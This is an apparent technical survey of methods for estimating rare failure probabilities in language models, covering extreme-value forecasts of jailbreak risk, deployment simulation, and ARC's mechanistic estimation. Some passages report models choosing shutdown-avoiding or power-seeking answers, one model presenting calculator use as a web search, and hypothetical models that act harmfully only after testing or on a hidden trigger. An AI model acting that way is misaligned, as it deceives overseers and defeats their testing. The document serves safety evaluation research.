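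For ten-token completions, copies of Gemma-2, a Google model with about 2.6 billion parameters, needed about 1,400 samples, compared with 350 for copies of GPT-2 Small. Across 80 events from both models, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the median saving in total computation was a factor of 5,670. Most of this saving comes from the large amount of computation that plain sampling needs at such probabilities, since training a copy takes the same amount however rare the event is.

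More complicated events gave smaller gains. When three given words had to appear in order, the rarest case had a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ and a gain of 35. When the words could appear in any order, the copy had to cover six possible orders, and the rarest case had a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ and a gain of 11. For the more common word combinations, with probabilities of roughly 10⁻⁴ and above, training took more computation than it saved.

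The path sampling of Dorman and colleagues missed every event with a probability below about 10⁻⁵ in a test that covered five tokens. It used the same surrogate for its score and 38% more computation than the trained copies.

| True probability | Trained copy | Path sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
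| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The chains could pass the usual convergence test without having found the event, because the test checks whether separate chains give similar results, and chains that have all missed the event can do so. The comparison used the same fixed series of tilts for every token, so stronger or better-chosen tilts might have found more.

### Ways of failing that nobody has sampled

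These results come from models far smaller than those behind today's AI assistants, and from events chosen because their probabilities can be checked. Yang and colleagues say that a realistic test would need harmful behaviours with equally reliable reference probabilities, which nobody has yet. They also warn that the observed weights can't guarantee that the copy covers ways of failing it hasn't produced. These unseen failures can make D arbitrarily large even when every diagnostic based on the samples looks good.

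Zhao and colleagues describe a check that requires one genuine failure, sampled from the original model for the same prompt. The sampler runs with this text planted among its own, and the text is kept through every selection step. The average logarithm of the estimate is at most ln P in ordinary runs and at least ln P in runs with a planted failure. A wide gap between the two averages is a sign of poor coverage.

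In the example with two phrasings, ordinary runs of 1,000 texts usually give about P/10. Nine in ten genuine failures use the ordinary phrasing, and planting one of these in a run raises the estimate to about 18P, which exposes the problem. The check would probably miss a route that accounts for only 1% of failures, but leaving out that route would lower the estimate by only 1%. The practical obstacle is finding a genuine failure to plant. If the original model fails once in a billion texts, finding one takes about a billion texts, unless a user has already run into one with the same prompt.

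## How does the risk grow from a test set to a deployment?

Elicitation probabilities vary enormously between queries, so a deployment of a billion queries will include riskier ones than a test set of a thousand, even if both come from the same users. Extreme value theory, the branch of probability concerned with the largest of many draws, gives a way to estimate how much riskier they will be.

### The largest of many draws

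Large deviations theory describes how the probability of an untypical result, such as a text with 5% bad tokens, shrinks as the text grows. Extreme value theory instead describes where the largest of many independent draws falls as the number of draws grows. The largest of N draws lies near the level that one draw in N exceeds. Any single draw is very unlikely to reach that level, but it is ordinary for at least one of the N to do so.

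The central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the largest of N draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The Gumbel family covers tails that fall roughly exponentially or faster, including Gaussian ones. The Fréchet family covers tails that follow a power law, and the Weibull family covers many quantities with a fixed upper limit.

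Both theories apply when each draw is itself an average. Suppose a model writes a billion texts of 1,000 tokens, and each token is independently bad with probability 0.01. The worst text has a share s of bad tokens for which exp(−1,000 × I(s)) is about one in a billion, where I is the rate function. This gives s = 3.6%, or 36 bad tokens, and including the prefactor lowers the count to 34. The slope of I at this s is 1.31, so each further bad token makes a text about 3.7 times rarer. Ten times as many texts would therefore add only about two bad tokens to the worst one.

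The logarithm of the share of texts above a given score therefore falls in a nearly straight line over a short range, with a slope equal to the tilting parameter λ. The slope steepens as the score rises, reaching 1.65 at 50 bad tokens, so extending the straight line from 36 to 50 gives a probability about 12 times too high.

### A line through the ten riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, extend such a line from a test set to a deployment. Their method has five steps:

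1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Rank the scores, and treat the i-th highest as the level that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries exceeds.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = b − aψ, to the ten highest scores.
5. Set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The score is −2.6 when p is 10⁻⁶ and 0.4 when p is one half. It rises without limit as p approaches 1, so the line never gives a probability above 1, however far it extends. A straight line in ψ also makes −ln p proportional to n^(−1/a), so every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

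Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has one of 10⁻⁵. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 5, and the forecast multiplies it by the same factor, 5/6, for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Riskiest query in | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
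| 100,000 | 3.47 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 million | 2.89 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 billion | 1.67 | 0.021 |

If p itself had kept growing tenfold, it would have reached 1 at a hundred million queries and an impossible 10 at a billion.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the line. The worst-query risk is the last column of the table. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. For a threshold of 1%, it is about one in a hundred million in this example. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. The riskiest 10,000 of a million queries give an aggregate risk of about 6%, nearly fifty times the risk from the single worst query, so a developer who looked only for dangerous individual prompts would miss most of the aggregate risk.

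One reason to expect a straight line is an analogy with training, since drawing more queries to find a riskier one is also a crude kind of optimisation. During training, the logarithm of a language model's loss falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used. The theorem about maxima does not guarantee a straight line at any particular size. For example, a Gaussian tail curves steadily, although its maxima approach the Gumbel family.

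### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. Measuring the chance of any harmful answer would have taken many samples per query, so Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single run of the model. They made forecasts for two Claude models and their base versions, using 100 to 1,000 queries, and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

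A second set of experiments used ordinary instructions instead of attacks. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, which tell a model what kind of assistant to be, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −ln p is log-normal. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude.

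| Forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful sentence, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful sentence, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choice, worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choice, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. For harmful sentences, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the others must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time.

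The errors for misaligned choices are small partly because the probabilities are larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. When no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the error rose to 0.19, against 0.28 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers averaged the answers over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

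The researchers also used the forecasts to plan red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, by choosing between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

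The probability of a fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked each for a key term. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability in the test set. Sampling could measure only fairly large probabilities, because 500 answers are too few to distinguish 10⁻⁴ from zero.

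Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence. They had another model reword 309 harmful queries 25 times each and used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest probability among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a probability of at most τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the task was easier because the new set was only about twice as large as the test set and nearly every original query had rewordings in both. The formula also does not extrapolate beyond the highest observed probability. Probabilities can vary widely between rewordings of the same query. The worst version of one query raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about 10⁻⁶ to 0.19.

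### Why the line can miss

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces the forecast's error to several sources, including noise in the ranks. Averaged on a log scale, the highest of m scores is about 1.8 times rarer than step 3 assumes, while the tenth-highest is almost exactly as rare as assumed. The fitted scores therefore rise too quickly with rarity, and forecasts from ten scores tend to be too high. This is consistent with the finding that only 34% of the original forecasts were too low.

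Curvature makes the forecast too high if the scores grow more slowly than linearly with rarity, as in the bad-token example, and too low if they grow faster.

The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of query that is missing from the test set. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time, and all other queries follow the table above. A test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such query, in which case the forecast for 90,000 queries is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The deployment will contain about nine such queries, so the true worst-query risk is 0.5. As with the missed region in the |x| ≥ 5 example, the problem can't be detected from the sample.

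Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They used 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic and eleven newer models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The elicitation probability was the chance that the reply begins with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This ratio showed no clear trend with model size.

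These conditions are harsher than those in the original experiments. The forecasts used only 44 test prompts, and choosing the worst deployment size for each model exaggerates the typical error. In a separate analysis of a similar offensive-word score on one small model, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. Forecasts of reply length and of a toxicity rating were too high at all three sizes. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that these scores approach an upper limit, which the line does not reflect. Because the error varies with the score and the number of test prompts, a fixed safety margin would be hard to choose.

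They propose fine-tuning the model so that a line through its highest test scores predicts its highest scores on a larger set. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning cut the error by a factor of about three. Earlier attempts on those prompts had produced models that used offensive words very rarely but were useless because they replied mostly in asterisks.

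### Extrapolating or counting

Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) make a more general criticism in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, a Winter Simulation Conference paper. They compared plain counting with estimates based on extreme value theory, requiring an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. To estimate a probability p, counting needs roughly 480/p samples, or 480 million for a probability of one in a million. For probabilities of about one in a million or higher, a standard extreme value method needed more samples than counting. When the tail was slightly different, more than a billion samples were not enough for the extreme value method to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁶ to within 10%.

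Two of the assumptions behind this result do not carry over to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. The result assumes a heavy Fréchet tail, whose exponent is hard to estimate, whereas a straight line in ψ corresponds to an exponential tail. For a distribution known to be exponential, a formula from Ahn and colleagues gives a sample size of about 150,000 at one in a million. The result also assumes a 10% target, which is far stricter than a safety forecast needs, since a developer may only want to know whether a risk is closer to 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁶.

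But the smaller sample size also depends on every observation following the exponential law and helping to estimate it, while the forecasts use only ten scores. Even if the tail is exactly straight, ten scores determine its slope only to within about a third. In the worked example, with the one-in-1,000 value held fixed, that puts the value for the one-in-a-million query between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻³.

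The choice of distribution also matters, whatever the target accuracy. Ahn and colleagues fitted two distributions to data with the same mean and variance and got tail probabilities that differed by a factor of about 1,000. They also point out that an error bound with 95% confidence may not be very reassuring when the event is catastrophic. For a planner who assumes the worst whenever the bound fails, the 5% chance of failure outweighs an estimated risk of one in a million.

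Counting failures directly is also a practical alternative to extrapolation at the sizes in the original experiments. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their deployments, which had at most 90,000 queries for the worst-query forecasts, could have served as test sets. Extrapolation becomes necessary at millions or billions of queries, where checking it was impractical for them.

### Checks against real traffic

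The largest comparison of forecasts with actual use based its forecasts on counts of misbehaviour in simulated conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying users' earlier conversations up to a certain message and having a new model write the next reply. A second model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the frequency of each kind serves as the forecast of its rate after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

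Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, that the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts did better for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. The largest error was in how often the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and shifts in what users asked mattered less.

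OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a limit that *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes. Measuring each conversation's elicitation probability, instead of recording only whether one reply misbehaved, would get more information from the same traffic and could supply the scores for an extrapolation.

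*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests estimating elicitation probabilities by splitting in activation space. But that method estimates how often random prompts make a given token the model's most probable one, whereas an elicitation probability concerns sampled answers to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues measure the right quantity with steered models. At 500 samples per query, however, a million conversations would need 500 million replies. Because the line uses only the ten highest scores, Jones and colleagues propose to stop sampling early on any query whose score is unlikely to be among them.

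## Can a rare output's probability be estimated without finding an example?

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of bits that looks random. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 256 bits. Suppose a network fails exactly when the SHA-256 hash of its input equals one particular string. Nobody has published a practical way to find an input with a chosen hash, but the probability of failure on a random 512-bit input is easy to estimate. The 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes are all about equally common, so the probability is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷.

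Tilting and splitting would not help here, because both need a score that rises as an input gets closer to failing. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of its hash, so an input whose hash matches most of the target's bits is no better a starting point than a random one. The estimate of 10⁻⁷⁷ comes instead from knowing how the hash function works.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how likely neural networks are to fail in a similar way. It worries mainly about a model that behaves well in training and harmfully afterwards. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, but perhaps so rarely that testers never see it. ARC argues that even a rough estimate could expose the model, because catastrophic actions are complicated and a harmless model would almost never take one by accident.

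### Presuming independence

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic exactly when three conditions hold, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and the conditions are known from the network's structure to be independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability to within 10% would take about 100 million samples, while estimating the joint probability directly to that accuracy would take about 10²⁰. Quadratic Logit Decomposition used the same idea by recombining two parts of an activation.

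Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed a general approach to such estimates in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). An estimator treats quantities as independent by default and revises its answer when there is evidence that they are not.

ARC illustrates such revisions with logical formulas. A clause such as "A or B or C" is true for seven-eighths of all assignments of true and false to its variables. If a formula requires 100 such clauses over 50 variables to all be true, treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, that a random assignment satisfies it. But if no clause contains a "not", an assignment with many true variables is more likely to satisfy them all. ARC's revised method therefore assumes the clauses are independent only among assignments with the same number of true variables, then averages over that number. For random clauses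 of this kind, the estimate rises to 0.0015, nearly a thousand times higher. Assignments with 33 true variables contribute most to this estimate, although a typical assignment has 25, so the calculation finds a dominating point without testing any assignments.

### Modelling one layer at a time

To apply this to a network, ARC treats the network and the program that judges its output as a single chain of layers, ending in 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The estimator starts with the distribution of inputs. At each layer, it chooses the member of a manageable family of distributions that best fits what the layer would produce. The estimate is the probability of a 1 under the final distribution. If the family consists of Gaussians and relative entropy measures the fit, the best choice is the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as what the layer would produce.

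A distribution can fit well overall and still leave out an internal feature that is active only in catastrophic cases, because such a feature hardly affects the fit on typical inputs. ARC regards finding a better measure of fit as a major open problem.

ARC also describes two more basic flaws. One is that the method doesn't retain how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a random-looking bit from the input, and the next computes the same bit again and checks that the two agree. They always agree, but an estimator without that information would treat the bits as independent and estimate the chance of agreement as one half. With 40 such bits, it would estimate the chance that all of them agree as about 10⁻¹², when the true probability is 1.

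The other flaw is that the estimator has no good way to treat activations that no input can produce. If it excludes them all, its answer is the exact failure rate for some set of real inputs. That rate is zero unless the set includes a failing input, so the estimator still has to find one. If it allows impossible activations, it can badly misjudge a network that checks its own values for consistency. ARC suggests tracking only summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, without requiring that any actual distribution match them all.

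### The matching sampling principle

ARC chose random sampling as the standard for judging such estimators. It calls an estimator "mechanistic" if it deduces its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a structural argument suggests that a network with n-bit inputs always outputs 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure connects the tested inputs to the rest.

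The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of the network, a mechanistic estimator can always do about as well as sampling. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and doesn't have to make sense to a human. For any number of samples N, the estimator must take no longer than N runs of the network, up to a constant factor, and its squared error must be at most the output's variance divided by N.

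An explanation could satisfy this condition by stating the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts and asks for the average over one part when the other takes a random value. The explanation is too short to list the average for every value. In another version, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, using an amount of compute comparable to training.

Matching the accuracy of sampling guarantees little about rare events. If an event has probability p, estimating it from N samples gives a squared error of about p/N, while always answering zero gives a squared error of p². Answering zero is therefore more accurate whenever p is below 1/N. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on the hardest networks will do far better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit.

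### Cumulants and rate functions

ARC's most developed estimator, cumulant propagation, describes each layer by its cumulants. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, the second is its variance, and the third measures how lopsided its distribution is. Several variables also have joint cumulants, the simplest of which is the covariance. All cumulants after the second are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

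Cumulants are the coefficients of the cumulant generating function, from which rate functions come:

Λ(λ) = κ₁λ + κ₂λ²/2 + κ₃λ³/6 + κ₄λ⁴/24 + …

Keeping only the first two terms gives the rate function of a Gaussian, which is a parabola. Each further cumulant can improve the approximation in the tail. In the example of a text that fails if 5% of its tokens are bad, the first four cumulants of a single token are 0.01, 0.0099, 0.0097 and 0.0093. The table shows the result of cutting off the series and taking the Legendre transform.

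| Cumulants kept | Rate at 5% | Failure probability for 1,000 tokens, to leading order |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.0808 | 10⁻³⁵ |
| Three | 0.0473 | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Four | 0.0425 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| All | 0.0413 | 10⁻¹⁸ |

A small error in the rate makes the probability estimate wrong by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the text. With four cumulants, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 3.5 at 1,000 tokens and about 260,000 at 10,000 tokens.

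### Carrying cumulants through a network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies cumulant propagation to fully connected networks, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Every layer has width n, the weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over random inputs. The probabilities here are therefore over inputs, whereas the earlier theorems concern random weights.

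Cumulants pass through a linear layer exactly. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, each covariance involves two weights per term, and each third cumulant involves three. If the terms are independent, the r-th cumulant of the sum is

κ_r(Σ wⱼxⱼ) = Σ wⱼ^r κ_r(xⱼ).

The weights are random and typically of size 1/√n, so the third and fourth cumulants of a unit's sum shrink like 1/n. The sums in a wide layer are therefore nearly Gaussian.

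The ReLU step requires an approximation. Suppose a unit's sum is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and write t for μ/σ. If Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of t and φ is the curve's height at t, then after ReLU

mean = μΦ + σφ and mean square = (μ² + σ²)Φ + μσφ.

For μ = 0 and σ = 1, the mean is 0.399 and the variance is 0.341. To leading order, the covariance between two different units is multiplied by the product of their probabilities of being active, which is ¼ if both have mean zero. The version of the algorithm that tracks two orders of cumulants alternates these two steps from the input to the output.

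Higher-order versions expand the activation function in Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian variables. Each cumulant after the activation is then a sum of products of cumulants from before the activation. The algorithm keeps only the largest terms in this sum. Terms in which the same unit appears more than once don't shrink as the layer widens, so the algorithm handles them separately. For odd orders, it also tracks one summary number from the next order up. When Wu and colleagues removed these two corrections, the error no longer fell with width.

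### How it compared with sampling

With cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that at any fixed depth, the best version reaches a small enough target mean squared error ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², which is n times as long. The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU. In experiments with wide ReLU networks, however, the error closely followed the predicted 1/nᴷ.

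For ReLU networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the algorithm sometimes reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm's error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because its code is not optimised.

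To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a 1. Third-order propagation took about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. When the probability was about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times lower than one in 5,695, its relative error was below 30%. Plain sampling with the same amount of arithmetic would have a relative error of about 1,000%. The algorithm did better than every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

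One alternative, which estimated the first three cumulants of the final sum from samples, did better than a Gaussian fit but worse than cumulant propagation. The third cumulant therefore matters in the tail, and cumulant propagation calculated it more accurately than sampling did. But none of the alternatives used importance sampling or multilevel splitting, which are the natural methods to compare against when the inputs are Gaussian and the score is graded.

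At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than always answering zero. The formula for the correction suggests that this is because the correction is small compared with the bulk of the distribution but not with its far tail. For a sum with mean 0 and variance 1, the third cumulant, κ₃, changes the probability of exceeding x by κ₃(x² − 1)φ(x)/6. If κ₃ is −0.1, the correction lowers the probability of exceeding 3 from 0.00135 to 0.00076, which is reasonable, but it lowers the probability of exceeding 6 from 10⁻⁹ to −2.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is impossible.

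The estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can also lower it directly. ARC intended activation extrapolation for this use. In a first demonstration of such training, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one without running either on any input. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### Why trained networks are harder

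Training can make specific high-order cumulants large. Suppose two independent variables are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third is their product. Every pair is independent, so all the covariances are zero, but the third-order joint cumulant is 1. If the last variable is instead the product of 20 such variables, the dependence first appears at order 21, and a layer of width 256 has about 10³⁰ joint cumulants of that order. An algorithm can't track them all, and it can't tell from the low-order ones which of them matter.

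ARC suspects that the estimator will need "advice" that is updated at each training step and identifies the important cumulants. The advice might describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doesn't expect this idea to work exactly as stated. For example, a network might first apply a hard-to-reverse function to its weights, and the structure that matters might then be in the function's output.

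The problem is hard even for very small trained networks. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has mainly studied the models that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these has ten parameters, takes two numbers as input and makes a mistake on about one list in 13,000. ARC's researchers calculated this rate from the weights by dividing the possible inputs into six regions, with the model linear in each. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so they used approximate symmetries to simplify their analysis of a 32-parameter model that takes three numbers. Estimating its accuracy this way was about as efficient as sampling.

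Researchers have not yet fully explained a 432-parameter model that reads ten numbers. They worked out approximately what five of its 16 hidden units do. Most of these five track the largest number so far, leaving out one or more positions. The other 11 units have denser connections, and the approximation errors add up.

The model is right on 95.3% of lists, so its mistakes are not rare. About 450 random lists are enough to measure its accuracy to within one percentage point. ARC says a mechanistic estimate as good as sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

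### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Estimation is difficult for deep networks even when they are untrained. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on cumulant propagation for random ReLU networks, using any method within a fixed computing budget. ARC expected the best possible algorithm to be mechanistic.

The first prize round used networks with 32 layers of width 256, and its best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* by AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC. The second round, which closed in October 2026, used networks with 16 layers of width 1,024 to give cumulant methods a better chance. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation had beaten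 sampling.

Many of the strong entries in the first round replaced random inputs with a fixed set of very evenly spread directions. One of them, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), had a public score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey by a participant, describes the most promising mechanistic entry, which compressed the fourth-order cumulants into a few numbers per layer. This entry cut the error of third-order propagation by 77%, but its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread inputs.

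The contest measured errors in estimates of the average output, so it doesn't show which method would best estimate the probability of rare outputs. An error that is negligible compared with the average could be far larger than the probability of a rare failure.

### Hard problems and hidden triggers

A more general objection is that accurate estimates are impossible for some networks. A network can encode any logical formula and fail exactly when its input satisfies the formula. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can count the satisfying inputs, even approximately. ARC accepts this and aims only for estimates that use all the information available to the training process. If the formula were chosen at random, multiplying the probabilities that its clauses are satisfied would give the correct average over all such formulas. If training selected a formula that is unusually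 easy to satisfy, the same estimate could be far too low, but a record of the training would contain evidence of the selection. Nobody has yet shown how to extract that evidence for a realistic network.

Even a correct probability can be falsely reassuring. Someone could choose an input, compute its hash, and build a network that fails only on inputs with that hash. The probability of failure on a random input would still be 10⁻⁷⁷, but the builder could cause a failure at any time.

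ARC recognises a similar problem with a model that waits for a particular input, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve. If testers can't produce that input, their test distribution may give it almost no weight. ARC proposes basing the distribution on everything the model can predict about its future inputs, which would require a way to extract that knowledge.

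## When do asymptotic answers mislead at practical scales?

A large deviation principle describes what happens as some quantity, such as width, text length or distance, grows to infinity. Real networks and texts are finite, so a correct theorem can still give a badly wrong probability for them. Some of these errors have known corrections, but others arise because the failure does not belong to any sequence with a useful limit.

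### Missing prefactors

In the earlier example of a 100-token text, where each token is independently bad with probability 0.01, the rate function gives a probability of exp(−4.13), or 0.016, that at least 5% of the tokens are bad. The exact probability is 0.0034. At 1,000 tokens, the rate function's answer is about 14 times too large. This error factor grows with length even as the relative error in the exponent shrinks, because a factor of 14 only changes the exponent from −41.3 to −43.9.

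Bahadur and Rao published the missing factor in 1960. Györfi, Harremoës and Tusnády (2012), in *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities*, give the version for counts:

P ≈ exp(−nI(s)) / [√(2πnV) × (1 − e^(−λ))].

Here λ is the tilt that moves the mean to the threshold s, and V is the variance of one token under that tilt, which is 0.05 × 0.95. The square root appears because only about 18% of tilted texts have exactly five bad tokens. Texts with six or more also fail, but each extra bad token divides the importance weight by 5.21, so together they add 24%. Multiplying 0.0161 by 0.183 and 1.24 gives 0.0037.

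Györfi and colleagues also rewrite the correction as the tail of a bell curve, with the threshold moved by a small fraction of a token. In this example their formula gives 0.00345, while the exact value is 0.00343.

A further error arises because the number of bad tokens must be whole. A text of 100 tokens reaches 5% with five bad tokens, but a text of 101 needs six. Adding one token therefore lowers the failure probability from 0.0034 to 0.0006, whereas the uncorrected rate formula predicts a fall of 4%. Rounding the threshold up to the next share that can occur, here 6/101, before using the formula corrects for this.

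For Gaussian inputs, the prefactor depends on the distance r of the nearest failing input, in standard deviations, and on the shape of the failure boundary there:

P ≈ exp(−r²/2) / [r√(2π) × √((1 − κ₁)(1 − κ₂)…)].

Each κ compares the boundary's curvature in one direction with that of a sphere around the mean. It is 0 for a flat boundary and approaches 1 as the boundary's curvature approaches the sphere's. For a flat boundary at r = 5, the formula gives 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, close to the true probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If the boundary bends towards the mean with κ = 0.5 in each of ten directions, the probability is 32 times higher at the same distance. *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2023) points out that the rate function alone cannot determine this factor. It also identifies the formula with the second-order reliability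 method, which structural engineers already use.

Calling tilting asymptotically optimal also leaves out a prefactor. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) proved that the relative error of one tilted sample grows like the square root of the distance to the boundary. With a flat boundary, the error rises from 2.4 at five standard deviations to 7.9 at fifty. This increase is minor, since the number of samples needed grows only elevenfold while the probability falls to 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. But because the error keeps growing with distance, plain tilting doesn't meet the stricter standard that Bai and colleagues call bounded relative error.

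The growth comes from samples that land well beyond the boundary, where their weights are negligible. Li and colleagues offer two remedies. The first keeps the tilted proposal but subtracts from each sample's result the result given by a quadratic approximation of the boundary, then adds back the approximation's exact average. This keeps the relative error bounded. The second draws the distance beyond the boundary from an exponential distribution and adjusts the spread along the boundary for its curvature. It also places a few samples below the approximate boundary, in case the true failure region extends there. Its relative error shrinks as the event becomes rarer. They tested the methods on a wave equation with thousands of random inputs. Their proofs require a smooth function, so they don't cover ReLU networks, whose outputs have kinks.

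### Many distant failures and one near one

A rate function depends on the distance to the nearest failure, not on the number of failures. For example, *Emergent failures and cascades in power grids* (2017) shows that the probability that at least one line in a grid overloads decays at the same rate as the probability that the most vulnerable line does.

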